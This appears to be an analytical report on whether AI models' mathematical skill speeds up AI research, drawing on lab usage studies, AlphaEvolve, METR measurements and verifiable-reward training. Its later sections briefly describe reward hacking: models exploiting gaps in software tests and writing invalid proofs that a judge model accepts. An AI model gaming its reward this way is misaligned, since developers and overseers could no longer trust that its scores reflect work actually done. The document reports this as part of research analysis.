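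Token counts can also understate the value of mathematical work. Ryu settled his question about Nesterov's method in three evenings of conversation with ChatGPT, which would use far fewer tokens than a group of agents running overnight. Chats outside Codex made up 0.2% of the tokens used at OpenAI, so even if all of them had been about the theory of machine learning, mathematics would have been a negligible share of the total. Yet a short derivation could be worth more to the company than a month of automated monitoring.

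Some mathematics uses a great many tokens. Claude used 31 million on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, enough to stand out in almost any researcher's usage. If OpenAI's staff often ran proof searches of that size to improve their models, one would expect the growth to be most noticeable in design or analysis, but OpenAI singled out technical help and monitoring. This is slight evidence against heavy mathematical use in AI research, though researchers may still often ask for a page of algebra.

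### Anthropic's survey and transcripts

Anthropic (2025) studied its own staff in August 2025, when Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were its best models. It surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 transcripts from Claude Code, its coding agent. In the survey, 55% used Claude every day to find and fix errors in code, 42% to understand existing code, and 37% to add new features. High-level design and planning were among the less frequent uses.

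The survey listed only coding tasks, so a researcher who used Claude mainly to check derivations had no suitable category. Anthropic also recruited respondents through internal channels and direct messages, and they did not answer anonymously. People who like Claude were probably more willing to take part, and employees of the company that makes it may have been reluctant to say it was unhelpful.

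The transcripts are more informative because Anthropic broke them down by team. The pre-training team works on the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text, so its work is about as central to AI research as any at the company. Building new features made up 54.6% of the team's Claude Code use, and much of this was running extra experiments. The alignment and safety team and the post-training team, which refines the model after that first stage, worked on visual interfaces more than other teams did, often to chart their data, but this was still only about 7% of their use.

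Staff estimated that they would never have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without it. One researcher described running many copies of Claude at once on different approaches to the same problem, and compared this to having "a million horses" instead of one faster car. Trying many ideas this way relies less on mathematical depth than asking a model to think very hard about one idea.

The interviews suggest that in 2025 researchers mostly did the hard thinking themselves. They used Claude for tasks that were dull or easy to check, and for code they intended to throw away. One said they did anything "conceptually difficult" themselves. More than half of the survey respondents thought they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. But this was already changing. Between February and August 2025, designing and planning code rose from 1.0% to 9.9% of Claude Code use, and implementing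 new features rose from 14.3% to 36.9%. These are shares of a sample, so they do not show how much the absolute amount of either kind of work changed.

### What Anthropic added in 2026

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that the increase in merged code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures quantity and not quality.

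In March, Anthropic also asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines* is more sceptical, and its title implies that a real fourfold gain would be a reason to expect very powerful AI much sooner. People are poor at estimating how long their work would have taken without help, and a single number for all research work cannot show which of the model's skills produced the gain.

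In one example, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and a little background. Claude went through the running jobs, changing one setting at a time, until it found an obscure debugging option that triggered the crash. It then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. The whole process took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would normally have needed two to three days. This was valuable AI research work, and it depended far more on patience and knowledge of computer systems than on mathematics.

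Another study looked at research judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher had gone in an unproductive direction, then asked different models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared each suggestion with the human's choice. It preferred the suggestions of the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and by April 2026 the figure was 64%. The comparison favours the models, because Anthropic chose moments when the human had chosen badly. In 127 other cases where the human's next move was already good, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. An assistant that can often improve on a person's bad decisions would still be useful, but someone would need to recognise which decisions were bad.

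Anthropic then tried to measure how much of its AI research Claude does. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, uses Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and arranged them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how people carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model gave the ratings.

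In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, compared with under 1% in February. Over 90% of the work reached at least the level of collaboration, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, but none was fully autonomous. The index gives more weight to tasks that take up more human working time, which avoids one weakness of counting tokens. However, it uses the company's own model to assess how much that model contributes, which makes the results harder to trust.

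These figures describe broad participation, which is different from human-level skill. In June, the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, still placed it "well below" the company's human engineers at automated AI research. A model can do most of the work on many tasks and still be a worse researcher than the people supervising it, especially if they keep the difficult tasks for themselves.

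### Google

Google has published much less about how its AI researchers work. It says that AI generates 75% of its new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and that human developers review the results. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* adds that agents and developers together completed one complicated code migration six times faster than was possible a year earlier. These figures cover the whole company, including many engineers who work on search, maps and advertising, so they are a poor guide to research at Google DeepMind.

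The Decoder reports that Google co-founder Sergey Brin, in an internal memo, required every engineer working on Gemini to use internal agents for complex, multi-step tasks. He wrote that Google "must urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution" and make its models the main writers of code. The order shows what management wanted, and perhaps that some engineers had not been using the agents much.

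Some Google DeepMind employees may also use Anthropic's Claude Code, according to a Business Insider report cited by The Decoder. Google already had strong mathematical models, which reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. If its researchers still wanted a competitor's model for programming, that suggests coding ability mattered more than mathematical ability in their daily work. This is a single report about an unknown number of people, but Brin's urgency about coding also suggests this.

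### Science that is not about AI

All three companies also use their models for research in other subjects, where the role of mathematics is easy to see. In February 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) described an agent for research mathematics, codenamed Aletheia internally. A mode of Gemini called Deep Think proposes a solution, a checker that works in ordinary language looks for flaws, and the agent revises its attempt and repeats the process. It also searches the web to avoid inventing references. Google DeepMind emphasises that Aletheia can report that it has failed to solve a problem, which saved its researchers time. If a system always produces something that resembles a proof, a mathematician has to find the mistake.

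The proofs by OpenAI and Anthropic belong in the same category, although skill at checking one's work might also help with building models.

Models can also apply AI research skills to science. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, with only high-level human input, trained a model that outperformed one recently published in the journal *Science* despite being 100 times smaller. A company that made its models good at AI research for its own purposes could get results like this with little extra effort, so in-house science need not have been its original aim, even when the results are impressive.

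### Mathematics within AI research

AI research involves real mathematics. One milestone listed on OpenAI's website is an October 2024 project on continuous-time consistency models, which generate samples such as images. The leading method at the time, diffusion, starts from random noise and removes it over many small steps, but OpenAI's method reached similar quality in two steps. "Continuous-time" means that the researchers treated the path from noise to picture as a smooth curve and used calculus to work out what the model should do at each point along it. An AI model that could reliably derive the formulas involved and find mistakes in them would be useful in work like this.

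First-hand accounts of models deriving training methods are hard to find. The accounts that OpenAI published in September and Anthropic published in 2025 and 2026 describe debugging, experiments and a lot of coding, but no case in which a researcher asked a model for such a derivation. OpenAI's November interviews come closest. According to The Rundown AI, interviewees said that Codex had helped generate key insights into pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra, whereas they credited humans with the ideas that OpenAI sampled for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. An insight into pretraining could be a derivation, but it could equally be a finding that one mixture of data works better than another. The same interviewees criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop".

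Anthropic's regular speed test is another borderline case. For each new release, the company gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without failing a set of checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was. Some of the improvements may require mathematical insight into the calculation, but the model finds them by rewriting the program, timing it and trying again.

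The strongest example of a model doing AI research from start to finish comes from Anthropic, which set agents to work on supervising a strong model with a weaker one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and recovered roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents recovered 97%, using about 800 hours of combined running time and $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

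Researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) largely expected AI to take over engineering before it took over generating ideas, and predicted that near-term automation would concentrate on coding. Two years later, one Anthropic employee described this division of labour, in which "humans have ideas" and the models implement and test them about ten times faster than before.

The lack of published derivations is only weak evidence that they are rare, because a company has good reason to keep a useful one secret. Anthropic let METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers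 move faster. A formula that made training cheaper would be that sort of information. Anthropic can announce that Claude writes most of the company's code without helping anyone copy its methods, so the public record probably makes internal use look more routine than it is.

Brin's memo at least shows that mathematics has a place in Google's plans. According to The Decoder's summary, he argues that better coding is a step towards AI that can improve itself, and that a sophisticated coding agent combined with AI that handles mathematical problems and experiments could eventually automate much of the work of AI researchers and engineers. But his instructions to the Gemini engineers concerned the coding agent, which he thought Google urgently needed to fix.

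## Would better mathematics speed up AI research?

Better mathematics would probably speed up AI research only a little at first, because researchers spend little of their time on mathematical derivations. It could matter much more if a derivation occasionally led to a cheaper way of training every later model, or if AI had already made the rest of the work very fast.

### Where the mathematics comes in

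A researcher might try to make a model learn faster by improving its optimiser, the rule that adjusts each parameter during training using the slope of the error with respect to that parameter. Plain gradient descent uses the same step size for every parameter. Adam, which Kingma and Ba introduced in 2014, keeps running averages of each parameter's slope and of the slope's square, then divides the first average by the square root of the second. Parameters whose slopes fluctuate widely therefore get smaller steps than those with steady slopes. Designing a rule like this takes some calculus and linear algebra.

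Scaling rules predict how good a large model will be from experiments on small ones. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used the formula

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where the loss is the model's average error in predicting text, N is how many adjustable numbers it has, and D is how many tokens it trains on. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became, and experiments supply the other constants. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a little calculus gives the best way to divide a fixed budget between size and text. Hoffmann's team concluded that the two should grow about equally. A budget 100 times as large should pay for a model about ten times the size, trained on about ten times as much text.

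Numerical methods deal with the rounding errors computers make. Training with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers saves memory and time, but a common 16-bit format has no positive number smaller than about 0.00000006, and some slopes are smaller than that. If they round to zero, part of the model stops learning. One remedy is to multiply the loss by, say, 1,024 before calculating the slopes, then divide the slopes by 1,024 in a more precise format.

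Kernels are the small programs that run on AI chips. A chip can often multiply numbers faster than it can fetch them from memory, so a good kernel uses each number as much as possible while it is in nearby memory. FlashAttention (Dao et al., 2022) is a kernel for the step in which a model compares each token with the others. It does more arithmetic than the ordinary method but runs faster because it moves less data. It gives the right answer only because an algebraic identity lets the chip process the comparisons in blocks and correct the running total as it goes. Similarly, chip designers want an arithmetic circuit with as few components as possible, but it has to be right for every input, and a proof is a good way to make sure.

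Researchers probably need statistics more often than other kinds of mathematics. Suppose a new training method raises a score on a 1,000-question test from 60% to 62%. The standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation, is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000, or about 1.5 percentage points for each score. For the difference between two independent scores it is about 2.2 points, so the improvement could easily be luck. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, 2024) found that Hoffmann's team had reported implausibly narrow margins of error for some of its estimates. Margins that narrow would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and the team had probably done fewer than 500. A model with a good command of statistics might have caught the error before publication.

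Most of the mathematics used in AI research is university-level. Once a model can do it reliably, getting better at research-level proofs may do little to speed up that research.

### How much time it could save

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as that part's share allows. If AI makes a share s of the work k times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

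1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

The unaffected work still takes 1 − s of the original time, and the affected work takes s/k. The shares in this table are assumptions chosen to illustrate the calculation.

| Change | Time remaining, out of 1 | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, 40% of the work, becomes 5 times faster | 0.60 + 0.08 = 0.68 | 1.47 |
| Derivations, 3% of the work, take no time | 0.97 | 1.03 |
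| Both | 0.57 + 0.08 = 0.65 | 1.54 |
| Coding takes no time, nothing else changes | 0.60 | 1.67 |

Derivations would have to fill 32% of working time for perfect mathematical ability to match the fivefold gain in coding. That might be true of a group of theorists, but probably not of a whole research organisation whose agents mostly write code and watch training runs.

However, if AI made everything except derivations ten times faster, derivations would grow from 3% of research time to almost a quarter, and eliminating them would then speed up the research by another 31%. A company that expects to automate nearly everything else therefore has a reason to improve its models' mathematics before derivations become a bottleneck. The same reasoning applies to anything else that AI fails to speed up, and waiting for training runs probably takes far more than 3% of the time.

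METR has measured k for one kind of work. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly gave participants one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts an existing model.) People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to do as well as people with Opus 4.6 did in eight, so k was about 1.8. If work of this kind made up a tenth of AI research, replacing the older model with the newer one would speed up the whole by less than 5%.

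METR assessed Anthropic's progress using mostly secret evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's conclusion as capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's part in the research, though with wide uncertainty. This figure measures the rate of progress rather than hours saved, so it does not test the table directly. But Anthropic's models were still relatively weak at mathematics in May 2026, when Epoch AI compared them with others. If they nevertheless accounted for most of the acceleration, exceptional mathematical ability was probably not essential to it.

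### What one good idea is worth

Amdahl's formula measures work in hours, but a good idea can be worth far more than the hours spent on it. If an afternoon's derivation halved the computing needed for every later training run, the formula would still count it as one afternoon's work. AI research has had some ideas of roughly this kind.

Hoffmann's scaling rule is one example of mathematics helping AI research. Under an earlier rule, published in 2020 by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, a developer with 100 times as much computing should train a model almost 30 times as large on only three or four times as much text. Hoffmann's rule favours smaller models trained on more text. Hoffmann's team tested it by training Chinchilla, which had 70 billion adjustable numbers, with about as much computing as DeepMind had used for its existing model, Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla beat Gopher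 on most tests and was much cheaper to run because it was a quarter of the size.

That was very valuable, but the mathematics was the easy part. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian et al., 2024) traced the disagreement between the two rules to experimental details, such as whether to count the computing in a model's last layer and how gradually each run started, so a better mathematician with Kaplan's data would have reached much the same wrong answer.

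The optimiser Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a better example for the objection. It treats the numbers in a layer as a grid instead of a list. An ordinary update tends to change the grid a lot in a few directions and very little in others, and Muon makes the change about the same size in every direction. The exact calculation is slow, so Muon approximates it with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, adapting a method that mathematicians had known for decades. A model with wide mathematical knowledge could plausibly suggest something like this.

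Estimates of Muon's advantage over Adam differ. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu and colleagues at the Chinese developer Moonshot AI (2025) found that Muon needed only about half as much computing as a standard version of Adam. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford (2025) tuned the competing methods more carefully and found that optimisers of Muon's type were about 1.4 times as fast as Adam on small models, but only 1.1 times as fast on a model with 1.2 billion adjustable numbers. Even a 1.1-times speedup would be valuable on a training run that costs tens of millions of dollars. But algebra could not have settled whether the right figure was 2 or 1.1, which required careful training runs.

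Proofs in particular seem to matter less than one might expect. Kingma and Ba's paper included a proof that Adam settles on a good answer under certain conditions. In 2018 Reddi, Kale and Kumar found a mistake in the proof and gave a simple example in which Adam fails. People kept using Adam because it worked on their models. Nesterov's method had been in use for about four decades before Ryu proved that it settles on a lowest point.

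So the objection is right about the value of ideas, but it gives a developer less reason to want a better theorem-prover than it first appears to. Mathematical knowledge can lead to a new training method, but researchers still need experiments to decide whether to keep it. If a model generated a thousand new optimisers in a day, its users would not have enough computing power to test them all.

### AlphaEvolve

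Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (May 2025) describes the clearest published case of the same system working on both open mathematical problems and AI engineering. AlphaEvolve writes programs, and it can improve anything that one program can describe and another can score.

The user describes the problem in ordinary language and supplies a starting program, which can be very naive, and an evaluator, a program that scores each attempt. For a kernel, the evaluator might check that the output is correct and then time the kernel on the chip. AlphaEvolve shows a Gemini model some of the better programs found so far and has it write a changed version. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the paper on 67 problems that Tao co-wrote, likens these changes to mutations. The evaluator then runs and scores the new program. If the program is correct and good enough, it joins the collection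 from which AlphaEvolve draws its next examples, and the cycle repeats many times.

If the system kept only the highest scorers, it would soon have a collection of near-copies and stop improving. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes two ways to avoid this. In an island model, several populations of programs evolve mostly apart, so one early success can't take over all of them. MAP-Elites keeps the best program of each type, such as the best at each length, so a short program with a middling score can survive long enough for a later change to improve it.

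The most relevant result for AI research was a speedup to a kernel that Google uses to train Gemini. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into pieces, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. By Amdahl's formula, these numbers imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of the training time. AlphaEvolve also sped up a FlashAttention kernel by as much as 32.5%. Google DeepMind said that optimising a kernel now took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work. For engineers with many kernels to optimise, saving that work may matter more than the 1% cut in training time.

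Outside model training, AlphaEvolve wrote a simple rule for Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while its processors are partly idle, and other jobs then can't use the idle capacity. The new rule recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and Google included the change in the design of a forthcoming TPU, its own type of AI chip.

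AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best method since 1969 had needed 49. Mathematicians found this exciting, but the faster Gemini kernel came instead from arranging ordinary multiplication to suit the chip.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that Google had used the system's algorithms in critical parts of its infrastructure, and that the system had also been applied to physics and electricity grids. The encryption project used AlphaEvolve to speed up calculations on data that stays encrypted throughout, again on TPUs. Other researchers used it to help prove that some problems are hard to solve even approximately, including a version of the travelling salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Outsiders have built similar open-source systems, such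 as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve.

People still have to decide what AlphaEvolve should look for. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes subject experts who spent many months working out which constraints and scores would guide the system to a valid solution. A poorly designed evaluator gives high scores to programs that don't solve the real problem, and users often discover what was missing only when they look at the results.

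AlphaEvolve is good evidence that skill on open problems can also improve a developer's own training. But that skill is writing programs and improving them against a score, which doesn't require producing long proofs. AlphaEvolve's gains of around 1% would not by themselves justify a large effort on mathematics.

### The matrix-multiplication theorem

Most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication, so a theorem about it might be the most likely kind to make training cheaper. In November 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4.

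The exponent describes how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices. An n-by-n matrix is a square grid of n² numbers. The ordinary method needs n multiplications for each entry in the answer, or n³ altogether. In 1969 Volker Strassen found how to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The four entries in each grid can be smaller grids, so a computer can use the same method to multiply those. Each doubling of n then multiplies the work by seven instead of eight, so the work grows as about n^2.81. Building up from small cases makes sense because, as Virginia Vassilevska Williams told Quanta Magazine (2024), it is hard to look at a 100-by-100 matrix and think of the best method. Mathematicians have not fully solved even the 3-by-3 case.

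By 2024 researchers had brought the exponent of matrix multiplication down to about 2.371, and many expected the true value to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the two results that make up OpenAI's answer. OpenAI published a method with exponent 9/4 in early October, and several mathematicians soon gave their own proofs of the same bound. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains the method for other specialists.

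OpenAI's November paper proves the other half, that no method can do better. The proof assumes that a better method exists and applies it repeatedly to shrink networks that check whether all the words in a list are different. Eventually the networks become smaller than a minimum size that OpenAI had proved separately, which is a contradiction. The Lean version covers the value of the exponent.

An exponent describes how the number of multiplications grows as n becomes very large, and it leaves out constant factors. Suppose a method with exponent 9/4 needs C × n^2.25 multiplications, where C is a fixed number. It needs fewer than the ordinary n³ only when n^0.75 is larger than C. For n = 16,384, a plausible size for a matrix in a large language model, n^0.75 is about 1,450. If C were 1,000, the new method would need about 30% fewer multiplications at that size. If C were a million, it would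 need fewer only when n exceeded 100 million. A matrix that large has ten thousand trillion entries, thousands of times the number of adjustable values in any publicly described model. The methods that brought the exponent down towards 2.37 had such enormous constants that nobody used them in practice.

Even a method with a small constant might not be faster in practice. AI chips have circuits built for ordinary multiplication, and a cleverer method usually needs extra additions and more movement of data. It can also make rounding errors worse, which is a problem because training already uses low-precision numbers. FlashAttention gained speed while doing more arithmetic, so a method that does less arithmetic can also be slower. Maier concludes that the theorem would not change practical computing.

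OpenAI's paper also proves that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions for any n of 2 or more. For n = 16,384 that is about 1.5 billion, whereas the ordinary method uses 4.4 trillion. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a practical method that improves on the ordinary one by a factor of nearly 3,000, but it doesn't show how to find one. A developer who wanted cheaper training would have done better to spend the money on kernels.

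### Choosing what to try

AlphaEvolve works on problems that someone else has chosen, as does a model that proves a famous conjecture. AI researchers have to choose problems as well as solve them. Computing power is limited, and a team that picks better experiments learns more from the same amount of it, so good judgement has some of the same value as a more efficient optimiser.

Pachocki's point about hard proofs also applies to AI research. A model working on a proof has to judge whether its partial results are bringing it closer to a solution, much as an AI researcher has to read one result and decide what to run next. In Anthropic's study of its own research sessions, another copy of Claude, acting as judge, often preferred a model's next step to the researcher's when the researcher had gone in an unproductive direction.

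That fits Pachocki's argument, but it doesn't show that the model learned to do this from mathematics. Practice at debugging programs would also teach a model to learn from failed attempts. One could test this by comparing many models of similar general ability to see whether those better at mathematics also chose better experiments.

Researchers also have to judge proposals before anyone has run an experiment. Baig, Joren and Benton built a test of this called TASTE (August 2026), which Anthropic described on its alignment research blog. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write AI safety research proposals, then recruited safety researchers to rate them. They used the ratings to make 92 pairs in which the experts had judged one proposal better. The best model agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree on 77%.

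With 92 pairs, random guessing has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so 60% is only about two standard errors above chance. It was also the best of several scores, and the highest score in a group is usually partly luck. The 17-point gap between the best model and the human figure is harder to explain by chance.

Leading models were already strong at mathematics by August 2026, so a score this close to chance suggests that mathematical strength is a poor proxy for this kind of judgement. However, TASTE measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research will succeed, so a model with better judgement than theirs would also lose marks.

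Models can do better than human researchers, even in alignment, when a problem comes with a way to measure success. Anthropic's agents did so on the problem of using a weak model to supervise a strong one. People had already chosen the problem and the scoring method, so the agents could try something, check the score and try again. Mathematical strength is a more reasonable proxy for this kind of work, since a model looking for a proof in Lean also gets a clear result from each attempt. It is a much weaker indication of whether a model would have picked a problem worth solving.

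METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, compares both kinds of work and reports new measurements of models' time horizons. A time horizon of two hours means that a model should succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. To estimate it, METR times people on each task, then fits a curve to the model's success rate as the tasks get longer. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about one hour. By November 2026 public models had reached as much as 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

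The same report included tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR had models design new evaluations of AI and its staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but the failure with evaluations is striking because designing them is an ordinary part of AI research.

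The 27-hour figure is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every alternative method. The horizons were less certain, because a consistent error in the human completion times could make them too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when it is scored automatically, and that solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems is not a 1,000-hour task. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's 372 results in October are not evidence that a model could manage one research project hundreds of times longer than a typical proof.

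Work inside AI companies seems to be harder for models than the benchmarks are. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's trend with figures from OpenAI and Google for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The companies define tasks and success differently from METR, so the exact ratios are doubtful, but different definitions alone are unlikely to explain such large gaps.

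Epoch AI also looked for an acceleration in AI capabilities and found one on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Progress on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, had not sped up in the same way. If gains in mathematics carried over easily to machine learning, progress on WeirdML should have sped up too. Epoch AI's explanation is that the benchmark gives models no external tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. There was also only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models appeared, so the analysis may have missed a real change.

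## Does training on mathematics improve models at other work?

Training on mathematics makes models better at some other work, most reliably at short programming tasks and less reliably at science questions. It helps little with tasks that don't resemble school mathematics, and other kinds of training can produce similar gains. These findings come mostly from small open models. OpenAI's researchers make a somewhat different claim, that mathematics is good for developing training methods for long tasks of every kind.

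### How a model learns from checked answers

Most public work on verifiable rewards builds on R1, a model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. For an experimental version, DeepSeek took a model trained only to predict text and rewarded it mainly for correct answers to mathematics and programming problems. The model's score on AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school pupils, rose from about 16% to 71%. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares a model's answers with one another and came from one of DeepSeek's earlier papers on mathematics.

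The model writes several answers to the same problem, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The algorithm then works out how each answer did relative to its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. Training then makes every token in a right answer a little more probable and every token in a wrong answer a little less probable, in proportion to the answer's advantage. A right answer has a larger advantage when right answers are rarer, and would get +2.65 if it were the only one of the eight.

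If all eight answers are right, or all eight wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem because there is nothing to compare. Researchers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) removed problems that a weak model solved at least 15 times in 16. They also removed problems that a strong model never solved, since these were often ambiguous or had a wrong reference answer. At each training step, they gave the model 512 problems and sampled 16 answers to each. The algorithm limits how much one update can change a token's probability, so that a few lucky answers can't distort the model.

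Later methods mostly keep this pattern. Group sequence policy optimisation, which Alibaba's Qwen team introduced in 2025, applies the limit to a whole answer instead of to each token. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes using this method on a programming model from Moonshot AI, and says that training with verifiable rewards is now a standard stage in making coding agents. Hidden tests supply the reward. Some fail until the agent has made the requested change, and others check that it hasn't broken anything that already worked.

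The method has a weakness on long tasks. If an agent makes 39 good moves and then a blunder, the whole attempt scores 0 and training discourages the good moves along with the bad one. In *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) addressed this in three puzzle games by using a solver program to score every move: +1 for a best available move, 0 for any other legal move and −1 for an illegal one. A small model solved 80.6% of Sudoku puzzles after this training, compared with 29.0% when it was rewarded only at the end. The scores have to be reliable, however. In Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes around a warehouse, success fell from 28.4% to 14.6% when the researchers gave each legal move a one-in-five chance of being scored wrongly. The approach also needs a solver program, and none exists that can identify the best next experiment in AI research.

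### Final answers and proofs

Mathematics supplies far more usable problems for this training than science does. Cheng and colleagues started with about 162,000 mathematics problems and kept 54,400 after removing duplicates and unsuitable items. They kept only 3,600 of 232,000 science questions. They filtered the science questions more strictly because both the questions and the checker were less reliable. The checker was a small language model that judged whether an answer agreed with the reference answer.

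Other subjects have automatic checks too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists programming, formal logic, factual questions and games, and warns that a model may learn to exploit gaps in a set of software tests. A model has less opportunity to do this when a problem's answer is a single number.

Proofs lack much of this advantage. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) explains that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs. DeepSeek trained another model to judge proofs and used its judgments as the reward. It then used extra computation to judge new proofs that were hard to check, and used the results to improve the judge. A model trained this way may learn to write proofs that the judge accepts even though they are invalid. Checking proofs in Lean removes that risk, but only for arguments that a person or model can write in Lean.

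Scoring a proof in ordinary language is closer to scoring a research plan than to checking a sum. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that try to do science, concludes that verifying what an agent did is often a bigger obstacle to training than the model's limited ability. The usual failure is reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without doing the task properly. A developer that learnt to train on informal proofs without reward hacking could use some of what it learnt to train models for other work.

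### What carries over in small models

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) tested more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning. Most of the models that did well at mathematics had not improved similarly on other tasks. The training method was the best predictor of whether a model's gains carried over. Gains from reinforcement learning usually did, whereas training a model to imitate written solutions often made it worse at other tasks.

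Huan's team tested this by training copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics problems. Some copies imitated a larger model's solutions, and another learned by reinforcement from its own answers. The reinforcement copy improved from 42.6% to 57.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 29.7% to 40.6% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. A copy that imitated long solutions did nearly as well on GPQA but fell to 21.9% on LiveCodeBench. Its score for following instructions dropped from 69% to 42%, while the reinforcement copy's stayed at about 70%.

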